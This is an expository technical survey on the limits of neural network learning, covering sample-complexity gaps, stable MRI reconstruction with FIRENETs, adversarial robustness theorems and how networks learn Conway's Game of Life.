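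The formula comes from working out how tall a hidden spike can be. The spike has to belong to the class, so even networks too small to produce it must come within n^(−α) of it, which limits its height. A network that allows steeper slopes can produce a taller spike of the same width. Larger weights allow steeper slopes, and so does depth, because a pair of layers can copy a signal many times and add the copies. Deeper networks can therefore represent taller hidden spikes, so β falls as L grows. The rate is exact because Grohs and Voigtlaender also describe an algorithm that achieves it, using samples on a regular grid.

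Polynomials have no such gap. A polynomial of degree n in d variables has about nᵈ coefficients. For functions that polynomials approximate well, the error falls as fast with the number of samples as with the number of coefficients. In one variable, a polynomial of degree less than m that is zero at m sample points is zero everywhere, so it cannot spike between them.

### Uniform accuracy in numbers

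The theorem on rates leaves out constant factors, which might have made the gap harmless in practice. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, worked out explicit numbers. Their targets are all the functions that ReLU networks can compute with L layers, at most 3d units per layer and weights between −c and c. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every point, an algorithm needs at least

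(2 · c^L · (3d)^(L−2))^d

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, that is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The bound allows the algorithm unlimited computing time and does not depend on any unproved assumption.

This number is enormous partly because the functions can take enormous values. Seven layers with weights of 2 can multiply a change in one input by about a trillion, so an error of 1/1024 is a very strict requirement. Regularisation reduces the number of samples. If the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 4, the general form of the theorem gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples for the same accuracy. For an error of 0.1 it gives less than one sample, so the theorem rules out nothing. The exponential dependence on dimension remains, but under strong regularisation it appears only when the required error is very small.

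### Average error and neural operators

Much of the difficulty disappears if the error only has to be small on average. In ten dimensions, a spike on a cube of side 0.1 occupies one ten-billionth of the space, so missing it hardly changes the average error.

For root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that β is at least 1/(2 + 2/α). This bound does not depend on the dimension and approaches 1/2 as α grows. At a rate of 1/2, a hundred times as many samples reduce the error tenfold. Their proof shows that the samples contain enough information to achieve the bound, but it doesn't provide an efficient algorithm for doing so. They also proved that β is at most 3/2, so β is smaller than α whenever α is greater than 3/2.

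*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) lowered this upper limit and extended it to other measures of error. These measures average the pth power of the error and take the pth root, so p = 2 gives the root-mean-square error and larger values of p give more weight to the worst points. The exponent β is always at most 1/p + 1/d, which is 0.6 for root-mean-square error in ten dimensions. When α is large, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 therefore takes between about 2,000 and 10,000 samples, ignoring constants, compared with at least 10²⁰ for the same accuracy at every point.

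The 2025 results also cover neural operators, networks that turn one function into another. A neural operator might take the temperature along a metal bar and return the temperature an hour later. Because its input is a whole function, which in effect has infinitely many dimensions, the term 1/d drops out of the limit on β. For two common designs, deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators, β is at most 1/p. If the error must be small for every input function in a compact set, no guarantee of the form m^(−β) is possible for any positive β. Grohs and colleagues conclude that operator learning is limited by the information in the samples, not by the range of functions that the networks can represent.

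### Worst cases and natural data

All these limits are worst-case results, meaning that every algorithm does badly on at least one function in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical functions are as hard.

The theorems also assume that we know nothing about the target except that networks of a certain kind can represent or approximate it. An engineer usually knows more, for instance that a simulation's result changes smoothly with its settings. This knowledge can rule out the spikes and reduce the number of samples needed to a practical level.

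Unlike the inputs in the mathematical setting, photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube of possible pixel values. A classifier usually needs to be right on most photographs, not on every possible input, and the theorems about uniform accuracy do not establish how many examples that takes. They are more relevant to a face-recognition lock, where an intruder may need only one input that the network gets wrong, or to a network used on data from a different source than its training data.

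Ordinary training also misses spikes, though the effect is milder. Berner and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks with random weights, in one and three dimensions, on 100 to 100,000 samples. Over 8,640 runs, they judged each training method by its result on the hardest of 40 teachers. The largest error was clearly higher than the average error, and in one dimension it seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. In one example with 100 samples, a narrow spike in the teacher between two samples caused the largest error, which was 0.0027, about eleven times the average.

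### Trained networks against polynomials

The name "theory-to-practice gap" comes from earlier experiments by Adcock and Dexter (2020) in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*. They used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, to train ReLU networks with 1 to 20 hidden layers. The networks were fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. For most functions, they trained each network on at most about 1,000 random samples, and they averaged the results over 20 sets of samples.

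For comparison, they fitted polynomials to the same samples by compressed sensing. This method writes f as a weighted sum of about 3,000 fixed polynomials and looks for coefficients that match the data and are mostly close to zero. It works well when a few of the polynomials account for most of f.

| Target | Compressed sensing | Best trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64), very smooth | nearly 8 correct digits | about 3 correct digits |
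| A less smooth function of 8 variables | error of about 0.02 | error about five times smaller |
| A step from 0 to 1, in 2 and 4 variables | error does not converge to zero | at most 2 correct digits |

In theory, networks can match the accuracy of compressed sensing on the first function, because a network can approximate the polynomials that compressed sensing uses. In practice, the trained networks were about five digits less accurate. Making them wider and deeper did not close the gap, and the largest ones did worse.

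The stopping rule may account for some of this difference. Most runs used single-precision numbers and ended once the mean squared loss reached 5 × 10⁻⁷. The typical error at the training points can then still be 0.0007, or about three digits of accuracy. But Adcock and Dexter also trained some networks in double precision until the loss was 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and these were typically accurate to no more than four digits, even on very smooth functions. Almost all of their remaining error was between the samples.

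Some trained networks also produced false spikes. One network with 20 hidden layers of 200 units had a spike near x = 0.2334, although its loss was below the stopping level and the data contained no noise. A network with 800 units per layer had several. The loss depends only on the sampled points, so training did not penalize spikes between them.

The step function offers a direct comparison with a constructed network. In one dimension, the formula

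ReLU(x/ε) − ReLU(x/ε − 1)

gives a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of ε. It has five nonzero weights, counting one bias, and its root-mean-square error is at most √ε. Two weights of a million are therefore enough for an error of 0.001. Adcock and Dexter found that the weights of their trained networks never grew large enough for such accuracy. Training started from weights close to zero, and the step size shrank as it went on, so it may never have been able to reach a solution with such large weights.

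The samples also limit the accuracy here. With 1,000 random points between −1 and 1, the position of the step is uncertain by a few thousandths, which alone can cause a root-mean-square error of a few per cent. A person who knows where the step is can write down the ramp and avoid both problems.

### Building the polynomials into the network

Adcock and Dexter also proved that, for very smooth functions, a suitable network and training method can match compressed sensing. They call this a *practical existence theorem*. Unlike the universal approximation theorem, it includes a way to train the network and the number of samples needed.

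*Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger version for holomorphic functions, which extend smoothly to complex-valued inputs. The solutions of many differential equations depend holomorphically on the equations' parameters. The theorem allows infinitely many parameters, as long as their influence decays quickly enough.

Most of the network is constructed. Its hidden layers compute Legendre polynomials, a standard family that begins with 1, x and (3x² − 1)/2, in three steps:

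1. A small group of units computes an approximate square. Two squares give a product, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.
2. A tree of these groups multiplies a longer list of numbers, two at a time.
3. Each polynomial is a product of simple factors, such as (3/2)(x − 1/√3)(x + 1/√3) for the third one above, so the tree can compute it.

Training adjusts only the weights of the output layer, one for each polynomial when the output is a single number. The loss is the root-mean-square error on the samples plus a penalty on large weights, and the penalty is heavier for higher-degree polynomials. The network's output is linear in these weights, so the loss is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. After training, each weight is approximately the coefficient of a known polynomial, which makes the learned function much easier to interpret than that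 of an ordinary trained network.

With m samples, the root-mean-square error falls as m^(1/2 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors, where p is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the influence of successive parameters decays faster. For p = 1/2 the rate is m^(−3/2), so ten times as many samples reduce the error by a factor of about 30. No method can improve this exponent for these functions. The guarantee requires the parameters to be roughly in order of importance. Otherwise, no method can learn the whole class from finitely many samples, even though a short polynomial approximates each function in it well.

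This result is compatible with the theory-to-practice gap because it concerns a different class of functions. The holomorphic functions in the theorem are limited in size on complex inputs as well as real ones, so they cannot have arbitrarily narrow spikes of a fixed height. Berner and colleagues had pointed out that this kind of knowledge about the target could avoid their bounds.

In ordinary deep learning, training sets the weights in every layer. Here it only fits the coefficients of polynomials chosen in advance, much as the special network for learning parity only runs an algorithm its designer already knew. The network can also be extremely large, since the theorem only limits its width to a constant times m^(3 + log₂ m), or about 10³⁹ units for 1,000 samples. Removing the unimportant polynomials after training reduces the width to about m². Adcock and colleagues see no benefit in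 using the network instead of fitting the polynomials directly, and present the theorem as a contribution to theory.

They expect current proof methods to give a rate of m^(−1/2) at best for networks in which training adjusts every layer, however smooth the target. Such networks can still do better than the constructed one on other kinds of function. The constructed network inherits the weaknesses of polynomials, which fail badly on functions with jumps. The networks that Adcock and Dexter trained reached one or two correct digits on the step function.

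## Robust networks that exist but that training does not produce

Trained networks can give the right answer for one input and a wrong answer for another that is almost identical. A network is *stable*, or robust, if a small change in its input never causes a large change in its output. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, this means a small change never switches the category. Sensitivity to small changes in the weights is a separate property. Researchers test stability by searching for the small input change that worsens the output most, which they call an adversarial perturbation.

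Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a network that outputs zero for every input is perfectly stable. Combining stability with accuracy is difficult.

### Images from too few measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures some of the frequencies in an image, and a computer reconstructs the image from them. If x is the list of N pixel values and y is the list of m measurements, then y = Ax + e, where the matrix A describes the scanner and e is noise. Scanners take fewer measurements than there are pixels (m < N) to keep scans short. Many images then fit the same measurements, and the reconstruction method determines which one is produced.

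Trained networks sometimes add false details to images. Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* shows a scan from the 2020 FastMRI challenge, a contest organised by Facebook and New York University, in which a network added a blood vessel that did not exist.

No method can be stable and also accurate on every image. Suppose a network reconstructs two very different images x and x′ to within ε, but their measurements differ by less than ε. Noise smaller than ε can then turn the measurements of x into those of x′, which changes the output by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2ε, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

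### A limit on every algorithm

Compressed sensing chooses an image x by minimising a quantity such as λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖. The first term sums the absolute values of the entries of x, which favours an x with many zeros. The second measures how far Ax is from the measurements y.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, asked whether an algorithm can compute a network that outputs these solutions. They proved that for every whole number K ≥ 3 there is a family of such problems for which the right networks exist, but:

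- No algorithm can compute a network with K correct digits for every problem in the family. A randomised algorithm cannot do so with a probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm always reaches K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- A single training example is enough for K − 2 digits.

Having K correct digits means that the output is within 10^(−K) of a true solution.

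The 2021 preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* contains the full proof. A simplified version for K = 3 needs only two unknowns and one measurement. The task is to minimize |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1. The solution sets the unknown with the smaller coefficient to zero. If both coefficients are close to 500, the solution is about (0.002, 0) when a₁ is slightly larger and about (0, 0.002) when a₂ is slightly larger. These solutions are about 0.0028 apart.

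An algorithm can read only finitely many digits of the coefficients before it answers. If the coefficients in the two cases agree on those digits, it must give the same answer in both, and in one of them the error is at least 0.0014. It therefore cannot guarantee three correct digits, that is, an error of at most 0.001. Tossing a coin to choose between the two solutions gives the right one half the time, and no randomised algorithm can do better.

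The family also includes problems whose coefficients are near 50 but never exactly equal, and these give the other two statements. The possible solutions to these problems are about 0.028 apart, so getting two correct digits requires finding the larger coefficient. Reading enough digits of the coefficients always reveals which is larger, but there is no limit on how many that may take. If only one correct digit is needed, either solution is accurate enough.

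The limits in the previous section came from having too few samples of an unknown function. Here the algorithm can have any number of examples at any finite precision. But the examples use rounded versions of the matrix A, and a solution that is correct for a rounded version can be wrong for A itself. Colbrook and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 examples with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. For K = 1, 3 and 6, the errors were about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003, each slightly too large for K digits of accuracy. Making the data a million times more precise did not reduce the errors.

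Extra computing power does not help, because the theorem holds even for an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem, which no computer can. It also applies to people who construct networks from the digits of A, but someone who knew by other means which coefficient was larger could write down the network immediately.

The theorem proves that such families of problems exist, but not that the problems real scanners solve belong to them. In the proof, the network has to give the right answer for only one value of y, so a network with a constant output would do. Correct digits are counted by absolute error. With coefficients near 500, the solution has a length of only 0.002, so a network that outputs zero already has two correct digits. The problems count as well-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the data cause at most proportionate changes in the solution. But the standard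 definition considers only changes too small to reverse which coefficient is larger, and it accepts either solution when the coefficients are equal.

*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) similarly proves that, in ordinary training, no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss of a certain shallow network. The theorem concerns the weights, so it leaves open whether an algorithm could closely approximate the function that the best weights compute.

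### FIRENETs

When the two coefficients in the example are equal, the measurement cannot distinguish (0.002, 0) from (0, 0.002). Colbrook and colleagues also construct networks for matrices that rule this out. They require A to have a *robust null space property*, which implies that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ C‖A(x − x′)‖

for all x and x′ that are sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. Two different sparse images then always have noticeably different measurements.

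The pixels of a photograph or scan are rarely zero, but most images are nearly sparse when written as a sum of wavelets, which are small patterns of various sizes and positions. For MRI, choosing the frequencies at random in a prescribed way gives A the property with high probability. The number of measurements needed is proportional to the number of important wavelets, up to logarithmic factors.

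The networks are called FIRENETs, for "fast iterative restarted networks". They work in three steps:

1. The network starts from a guess, usually zero for every entry.
2. Each group of layers carries out one step of a standard optimisation method, which moves the guess towards a lower value of λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖.
3. After a few steps, the network rescales the problem and restarts the method from the current guess.

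The weights come from A and a few settings chosen in advance, so the network needs no example images. If the noise and the distance from x to a sparse vector are both at most δ, the error is at most a constant times (δ + e^(−n)). Without the restarts, the e^(−n) term would be replaced by one that shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The number of layers is proportional to n, and each layer has at most 2(N + m) units.

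An optimisation method alone guarantees only an x that nearly minimises λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖. In the two-coefficient example, both candidate solutions do this, but one is wrong. The null space property ensures that any x that nearly minimises this expression is also close to the correct image.

In one test, a FIRENET given 15% of the measurements, with 2% noise added, reached its best accuracy in fewer than 20 steps. Comparable methods typically take hundreds or thousands.

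Colbrook and colleagues also searched for adversarial perturbations against a FIRENET and against AUTOMAP, a trained network that its developers had described in *Nature* as having "superior immunity to noise". Small perturbations completely deformed AUTOMAP's images. They tuned the search against the FIRENET much more carefully and used perturbations at least as large, but the error never grew beyond roughly the size of the perturbation. A failed search does not prove stability, but the theorem covers every perturbation. Passing AUTOMAP's deformed output through a 25-layer FIRENET repaired the image, and the combined network was also stable.

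Training can also produce a stable network, but the network can then lose fine detail. Colbrook and colleagues trained two copies of a U-net, a standard architecture for images, on pictures of ellipses. They then added a tiny line of text, "can u see it?", to a test image. The copy trained on clean measurements reproduced the text but was unstable, while the copy trained on noisy measurements was stable but erased the text almost entirely. In a medical scan, such an error could hide a small tumour. The FIRENET balanced stability and accuracy, although its accuracy depends on the image being nearly sparse in wavelets.

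*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) presents ACID, which adds compressed sensing to a deep network. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) studies when stable networks can reconstruct x from measurements that depend on it nonlinearly. Colbrook lists later work on restarts, including a 2025 scheme with no parameters to set. He also extends the guarantees to tasks such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

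### Classifiers that are too small to be stable

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, proved a result about classifiers that label each point of the cube [0, 1]ᵈ as 0 or 1, for d ≥ 2. They fix a ReLU architecture whose hidden layers have N₁, N₂, … units. For certain labelling functions and distributions of data, they suppose that the training and test points together number at least

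C · q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯]^(3/2),

where C is an unspecified constant and q is any whole number. If there are also enough points for the desired probability, then with that probability all of the following hold:

- Some network with this architecture labels every training and test point correctly.
- Every network with this architecture is unstable. A single perturbation, which changes at most two coordinates, makes its output wrong by at least 1/2 at q or more of the points. The perturbation can be as small as desired, provided its size is fixed before the distribution is chosen.
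- A network with a different architecture labels all the points correctly, along with a small region around each.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that training a fixed architecture cannot eliminate instability, and that adding data can make it worse. They explain that the successful network relies on a feature that predicts the label well but is unstable.

The result holds for any training method because no setting of the weights would make the network stable. The obstacle is what the architecture can represent. The stable network needs dimensions that change with the data, and in practice developers can choose a larger architecture when they have more data.

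The theorem is also of limited use for large networks because it requires so many points. For one hidden layer of 100 units and q = 10, it requires about 32,000 × C points. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, even q = 1 requires about 10⁴⁵ × C. The guaranteed stable regions are also tiny. With 1,000 training points, at most 1,000 test points and a 10% chance of failure, their radius would be 10⁻¹⁶ if C were 1, which is about the size of a rounding error in double-precision numbers.

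### Two solutions with the same architecture

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir show that robust weights exist for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, but that gradient descent on the same architecture is biased towards non-robust weights.

For example, take 10,000 training examples in 10,000 dimensions. Example i has the value 100 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. The first 5,000 examples are positive and the rest are negative, and the sign of the network's output is its answer. Give the network one hidden unit per coordinate, and let the output be the sum of the positive examples' units minus the sum of the negative examples' units. Two choices for unit j are:

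- robust: ReLU(0.02xⱼ − 1)
- fragile: ReLU(0.01xⱼ)

With either choice, the output is exactly 1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one. Suppose we change a positive example by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. The change has length 2.8, compared with 100 for the example itself. In the fragile network, each of the 5,000 negative units now outputs 0.0004. Together they subtract 2 from the network's output, which flips it from 1 to −1. In the robust network, those units stay at 0 because each responds only when its coordinate exceeds 50. Flipping the robust network's output takes a change of length at least 50.

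The fragile network's squared weights add up to 10,001, compared with 20,004 for the robust one. An even smaller network has only two hidden units, one for 0.01 times the sum of the positive examples' coordinates and one for 0.01 times the sum of the negative examples' coordinates. Its squared weights add up to 3, and the same perturbation makes it misclassify.

Small weights matter because of an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies to the logistic and exponential losses, two common losses for classification. Once the network labels all the training examples correctly, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of a stationary point of another problem: minimise the sum of the squared weights while keeping the output at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones. Vardi and colleagues proved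 that every such stationary point is fragile if the data meet three conditions:

- Each of the m examples has length √d, where d is the number of dimensions.
- Each label has at least a fixed share of the examples.
- m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples. The inner product measures how far two examples point in the same direction.

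The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting it from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, flips the network's answer. Its length is at most of order √(d/m).

In the example with 10,000 dimensions, all the inner products are 0, so the theorem covers up to 3,333 examples. When the number of examples m grows in proportion to the dimension d, the length of the perturbation that flips the trained network's answers stays below a constant. For random examples, m can be only about √d/log d, and the perturbation has a length of about d^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. In both cases, robust weights exist if the network has at least m hidden units, and flipping the answers of a network with those weights takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. For random examples in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants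 and logarithms, a perturbation of length 10 flips the trained network's answers, while the robust network's answers flip only at a length of 100.

The theorem holds for any number of hidden units and any initialisation from which the loss reaches zero. The same perturbation fools every network that gradient flow might produce from the data. This matches the common observation that an adversarial perturbation made for one network often fools others.

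Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with more examples than the theorem allows. They trained networks of 1,000 hidden units on up to d^1.5 random examples with random labels, where the dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had outputs close to the smallest correct margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's classification of all of these. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

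These runs continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰ and measured stability only on the training examples. The theorem also does not apply to data in tight clusters, unless the examples with the smallest margin meet its conditions by themselves.

Robust weights exist and training can reduce the loss, but the resulting network can still be fragile. Robust and fragile weights can both bring the loss as close to zero as desired.

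### Adversarial training and other remedies

Adversarial training changes the loss to include stability. For each example, it searches for the small change to the input that is most damaging and trains the network to give the right answer on the changed input too. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues does not cover this modified loss. Robust weights exist in the architectures they study, so adversarial training might find them. In the setting of Bastounis and colleagues, no such weights exist, and adversarial training can improve stability only by reducing accuracy.

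Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy in image reconstruction. Colbrook and colleagues consider two training images with identical measurements. The network that minimises the adversarial loss outputs the average of the two images, so its error on each is half the distance between them. More training cannot fix this, because the measurements cannot be used to tell the images apart.

A different activation function might make a classifier more robust, depending on which weights training reaches. Suppose each hidden unit in the example squares its ReLU output. In the fragile network with one unit per coordinate, squaring shrinks the total of the 5,000 small contributions from 2 to 0.0008, and the answer no longer flips. In the network with two hidden units, the unit for negative examples outputs 4 instead of 2, which makes the problem worse. Squaring therefore helps only if training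 keeps the examples in separate units. Li, Pan, Lyu and Li, in a 2024 paper cited by *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), attribute non-robustness to a bias of gradient descent towards averaging features.

Whether gradient descent favours fragile networks depends on the data. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for orthonormal Gaussian mixtures, in which the examples cluster around centres at right angles to one another.

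## The Game of Life: a minimal network and the larger ones that can learn it

Making a network larger helps gradient descent learn the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, although it does not help with parity. Small networks that can represent the game's rule exactly usually fail to learn it, while larger ones often succeed.

The game takes place on a grid of cells, each live (1) or dead (0). All the cells change at once, and the new state of each depends only on its current state and its eight neighbours:

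- A cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live or stays live.
- A cell with exactly two live neighbours keeps its state.
- Every other cell dies or stays dead.

### A network with 25 weights

The rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so it suits a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give weights that compute one step exactly. For a cell with state c and n live neighbours, the network computes:

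- h₁ = ReLU(n + 0.1c − 3)
- h₂ = ReLU(n + c − 2)
- y = ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁)

The first two lines are 3 × 3 filters. The filter for h₁ has a weight of 0.1 for the centre and 1 for each neighbour, and the filter for h₂ has a weight of 1 for all nine cells.

Take a live cell with three live neighbours. Here h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = 2, so y = 2 − 1 = 1 and the cell stays live. With a fourth live neighbour, h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 3. Then h₂ − 10h₁ is −8, so y = 0 and the cell dies. The other cases work the same way:

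| Live neighbours | Dead cell: h₁, h₂, y | Live cell: h₁, h₂, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.1, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | 1.1, 3, 0 |

With more than four live neighbours, h₂ − 10h₁ is even lower, so y stays at 0. A last layer computes a sigmoid of 40y − 20, which is extremely close to 0 or 1. This layer barely changes the value of y, but it makes training easier. The network has 25 weights, including biases.

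Because y is always exactly 0 or 1, it can be the input to another copy of the network. A stack of n copies with one sigmoid layer at the end predicts the board n steps ahead, using 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights, or 11 layers and 117 weights for five steps. Springer and Kenyon call this architecture minimal, meaning that no ordinary layered ReLU network with fewer layers or filters can make the same predictions. An even smaller network is possible with a shortcut connection and a less common activation function.

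### How often training succeeds

Springer and Kenyon trained networks of the minimal size, and others with up to 24 times as many filters per layer, to predict one to five steps ahead. They trained each kind of network from 64 random initialisations, using the Adam optimiser and a million random boards of 32 × 32 cells. A run counted as a success only if the network learned the rule perfectly.

With the minimal architecture, 3 of the 64 one-step runs succeeded, and none of the runs for two or more steps did. More than half of the one-step runs succeeded once the layers had three times as many filters, and more than half of the two-step runs succeeded with four times as many. For three or more steps, half or fewer of the runs succeeded even with 24 times as many filters. Oddly, four-step networks did better than three-step ones, possibly by chance.

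The one-step failures are optimisation errors, because the minimal architecture can represent the rule exactly and the training data is sufficient. There are only 512 possible patterns of nine cells, and a million boards contain each of them many times.

Success also depended on the initial weights. Springer and Kenyon took one initialisation from which a minimal network had learned the rule, changed the signs of some randomly chosen weights and trained again, with 128 runs for each number of changes. Changing one sign made about 20% of the runs fail, and after four to six changes most failed. Changing one sign in the trained weights instead, then retraining, made about 90% fail. Good initialisations are therefore fragile, but even with three signs changed, at least half the runs succeeded, compared with 5% from fresh random weights.

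The density of live cells on the training boards also affected how often the minimal network succeeded. In the main experiment, this density varied from board to board. When Springer and Kenyon fixed it at 35%, the success rate rose to 14%, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. They suggest that the best density is about 38%, which leaves the most cells alive after one step. Such boards contain many cells with exactly two or three live neighbours, the cases that a network needs to distinguish from the rest. On very sparse boards, a network can do well by predicting that every cell will be dead.

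### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Springer and Kenyon explain their results with the lottery ticket hypothesis (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). The hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its original initial weights for at most the same number of steps.

Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets by training a network, pruning its smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and training again. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights learned faster than the full network and was slightly more accurate. When they gave the same connections new random weights, training took 2.5 times as long. The ticket's success therefore depended on its initial weights as well as its connections.

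Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, though they called this untested. If so, larger networks would be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Springer and Kenyon's explanation relies on this conjecture.

A rough calculation shows that Springer and Kenyon's one-step results are compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis. A network with three times the minimal number of filters has six 3 × 3 filters and three units that combine them, so it can be split into three separate minimal networks. If each had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 13% of the time, much less than the observed rate of over 50%. But choosing any two filters and any one combining unit gives 45 overlapping minimal networks. If these succeeded independently, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. They share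 weights, so they are not independent, and a rate between 13% and 89% is plausible. This is only indirect evidence, since Springer and Kenyon did not prune their larger networks to look for a winning ticket.

Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, offer an explanation that does not depend on a lucky subnetwork. A wider network has many more ways to represent the same function. In the Life network, for example, two copies of the unit h₁ can replace the single unit with an outgoing weight of −10 if their own outgoing weights add up to −10, such as −4 and −6. Sareen and colleagues prove that, once a network is wide enough, the chance of starting within a given distance of a perfect solution grows with its width. Some of the additional solutions also lie in parts of the loss surface where gradient descent makes faster progress.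 In their experiments, wider networks converged faster.

### Good subnetworks without training

A large enough random network also contains a subnetwork that works without any training. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) prove this for any target ReLU network with l layers and suitably bounded weights. Their random network has 2l layers, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If it is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, some of its weights can be set to zero so that its output is within ε of the target's for every input of length at most 1. The required width is polynomial in the target's size, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The subnetwork has at most a constant factor more weights than the target.

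The proof replaces each weight w of the target separately, in three steps:

1. Write wx as ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx).
2. A random hidden unit connected only to x contributes u·ReLU(vx), where u and v are random. Look for a unit with positive u and uv close to w, which supplies the first term, and a unit with negative u and uv close to w, which supplies the second.
3. Keep these two units and prune the others.

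For w = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, about one random unit in 290 can supply the first term. Among 2,000 units, the chance of finding at least one such unit is about 99.9%.

Later proofs need far fewer spare units because they approximate each target weight with a sum of several random weights, as *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) explains. A set of k numbers has 2ᵏ subsets, so a small set usually has a subset whose sum is close to the target. According to *LotteryCodec* (2025), two papers from 2020 used this method to reduce the bounds to logarithmic order, and a 2022 paper extended the result to convolutional networks like those for Life.

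The theorem shows that a good subnetwork exists but not that gradient descent will find it. In the proof, the weights never change, and choosing what to prune requires already knowing the target. Malach and colleagues point out that finding the best subnetwork from data is computationally hard in general, because an efficient method could also be used to fit the best two-layer network, which is itself a hard problem.

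A network can contain a good subnetwork and still fail to learn the task through training. A wide enough random network contains a subnetwork that computes the parity of 30 bits, up to a scale factor, but gradient descent fails to learn this function.

### Minimal networks that do learn

A larger network is not the only remedy for Life. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, kept the minimal number of filters but tuned the learning rate, or step size. They compared ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in the first layer. They also compared random boards with a single 64 × 64 board that they had designed to contain the important patterns in several orientations. With Adam, the success rates over 100 runs were:

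| Task | Activation | Random boards | Designed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | ReLU | 24% | 25% |
| One step | tanh | 89% | 96% |
| Two steps | ReLU | 8% | 25% |
| Two steps | tanh | 44% | 81% |

The two-step networks in the table apply the same 23 weights twice. The reported rates may be slightly optimistic because Bibin and Dereventsov chose the learning rates using the same random datasets. None of their minimal networks learned to predict three or more steps.

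In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) tested ten activation functions in the minimal one-step network. ReLU failed in all 16 runs, while squaring the input succeeded in 15 of 16 without adding any weights. A quadratic polynomial with trainable coefficients, which adds nine weights, succeeded in all 128 runs of a later experiment.

Ahmed and Davis argue that ReLU suits the rule poorly because a cell lives only if its number of live neighbours is neither too low nor too high. A parabola fits this pattern well. If n is the number of live neighbours and c is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, the cell is live at the next step exactly when n + c/2 is within 0.5 of 3. So (n + c/2 − 3)² is at most 0.25 for cells that will be live and at least 1 for cells that will be dead.

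Factors other than the activation function also affect whether training succeeds. Tanh failed in all 16 of Ahmed and Davis's runs, although it had worked well for Bibin and Dereventsov. The two experiments differed in several ways, and the learning rate was 30 times higher in Bibin and Dereventsov's runs with Adam on random boards.

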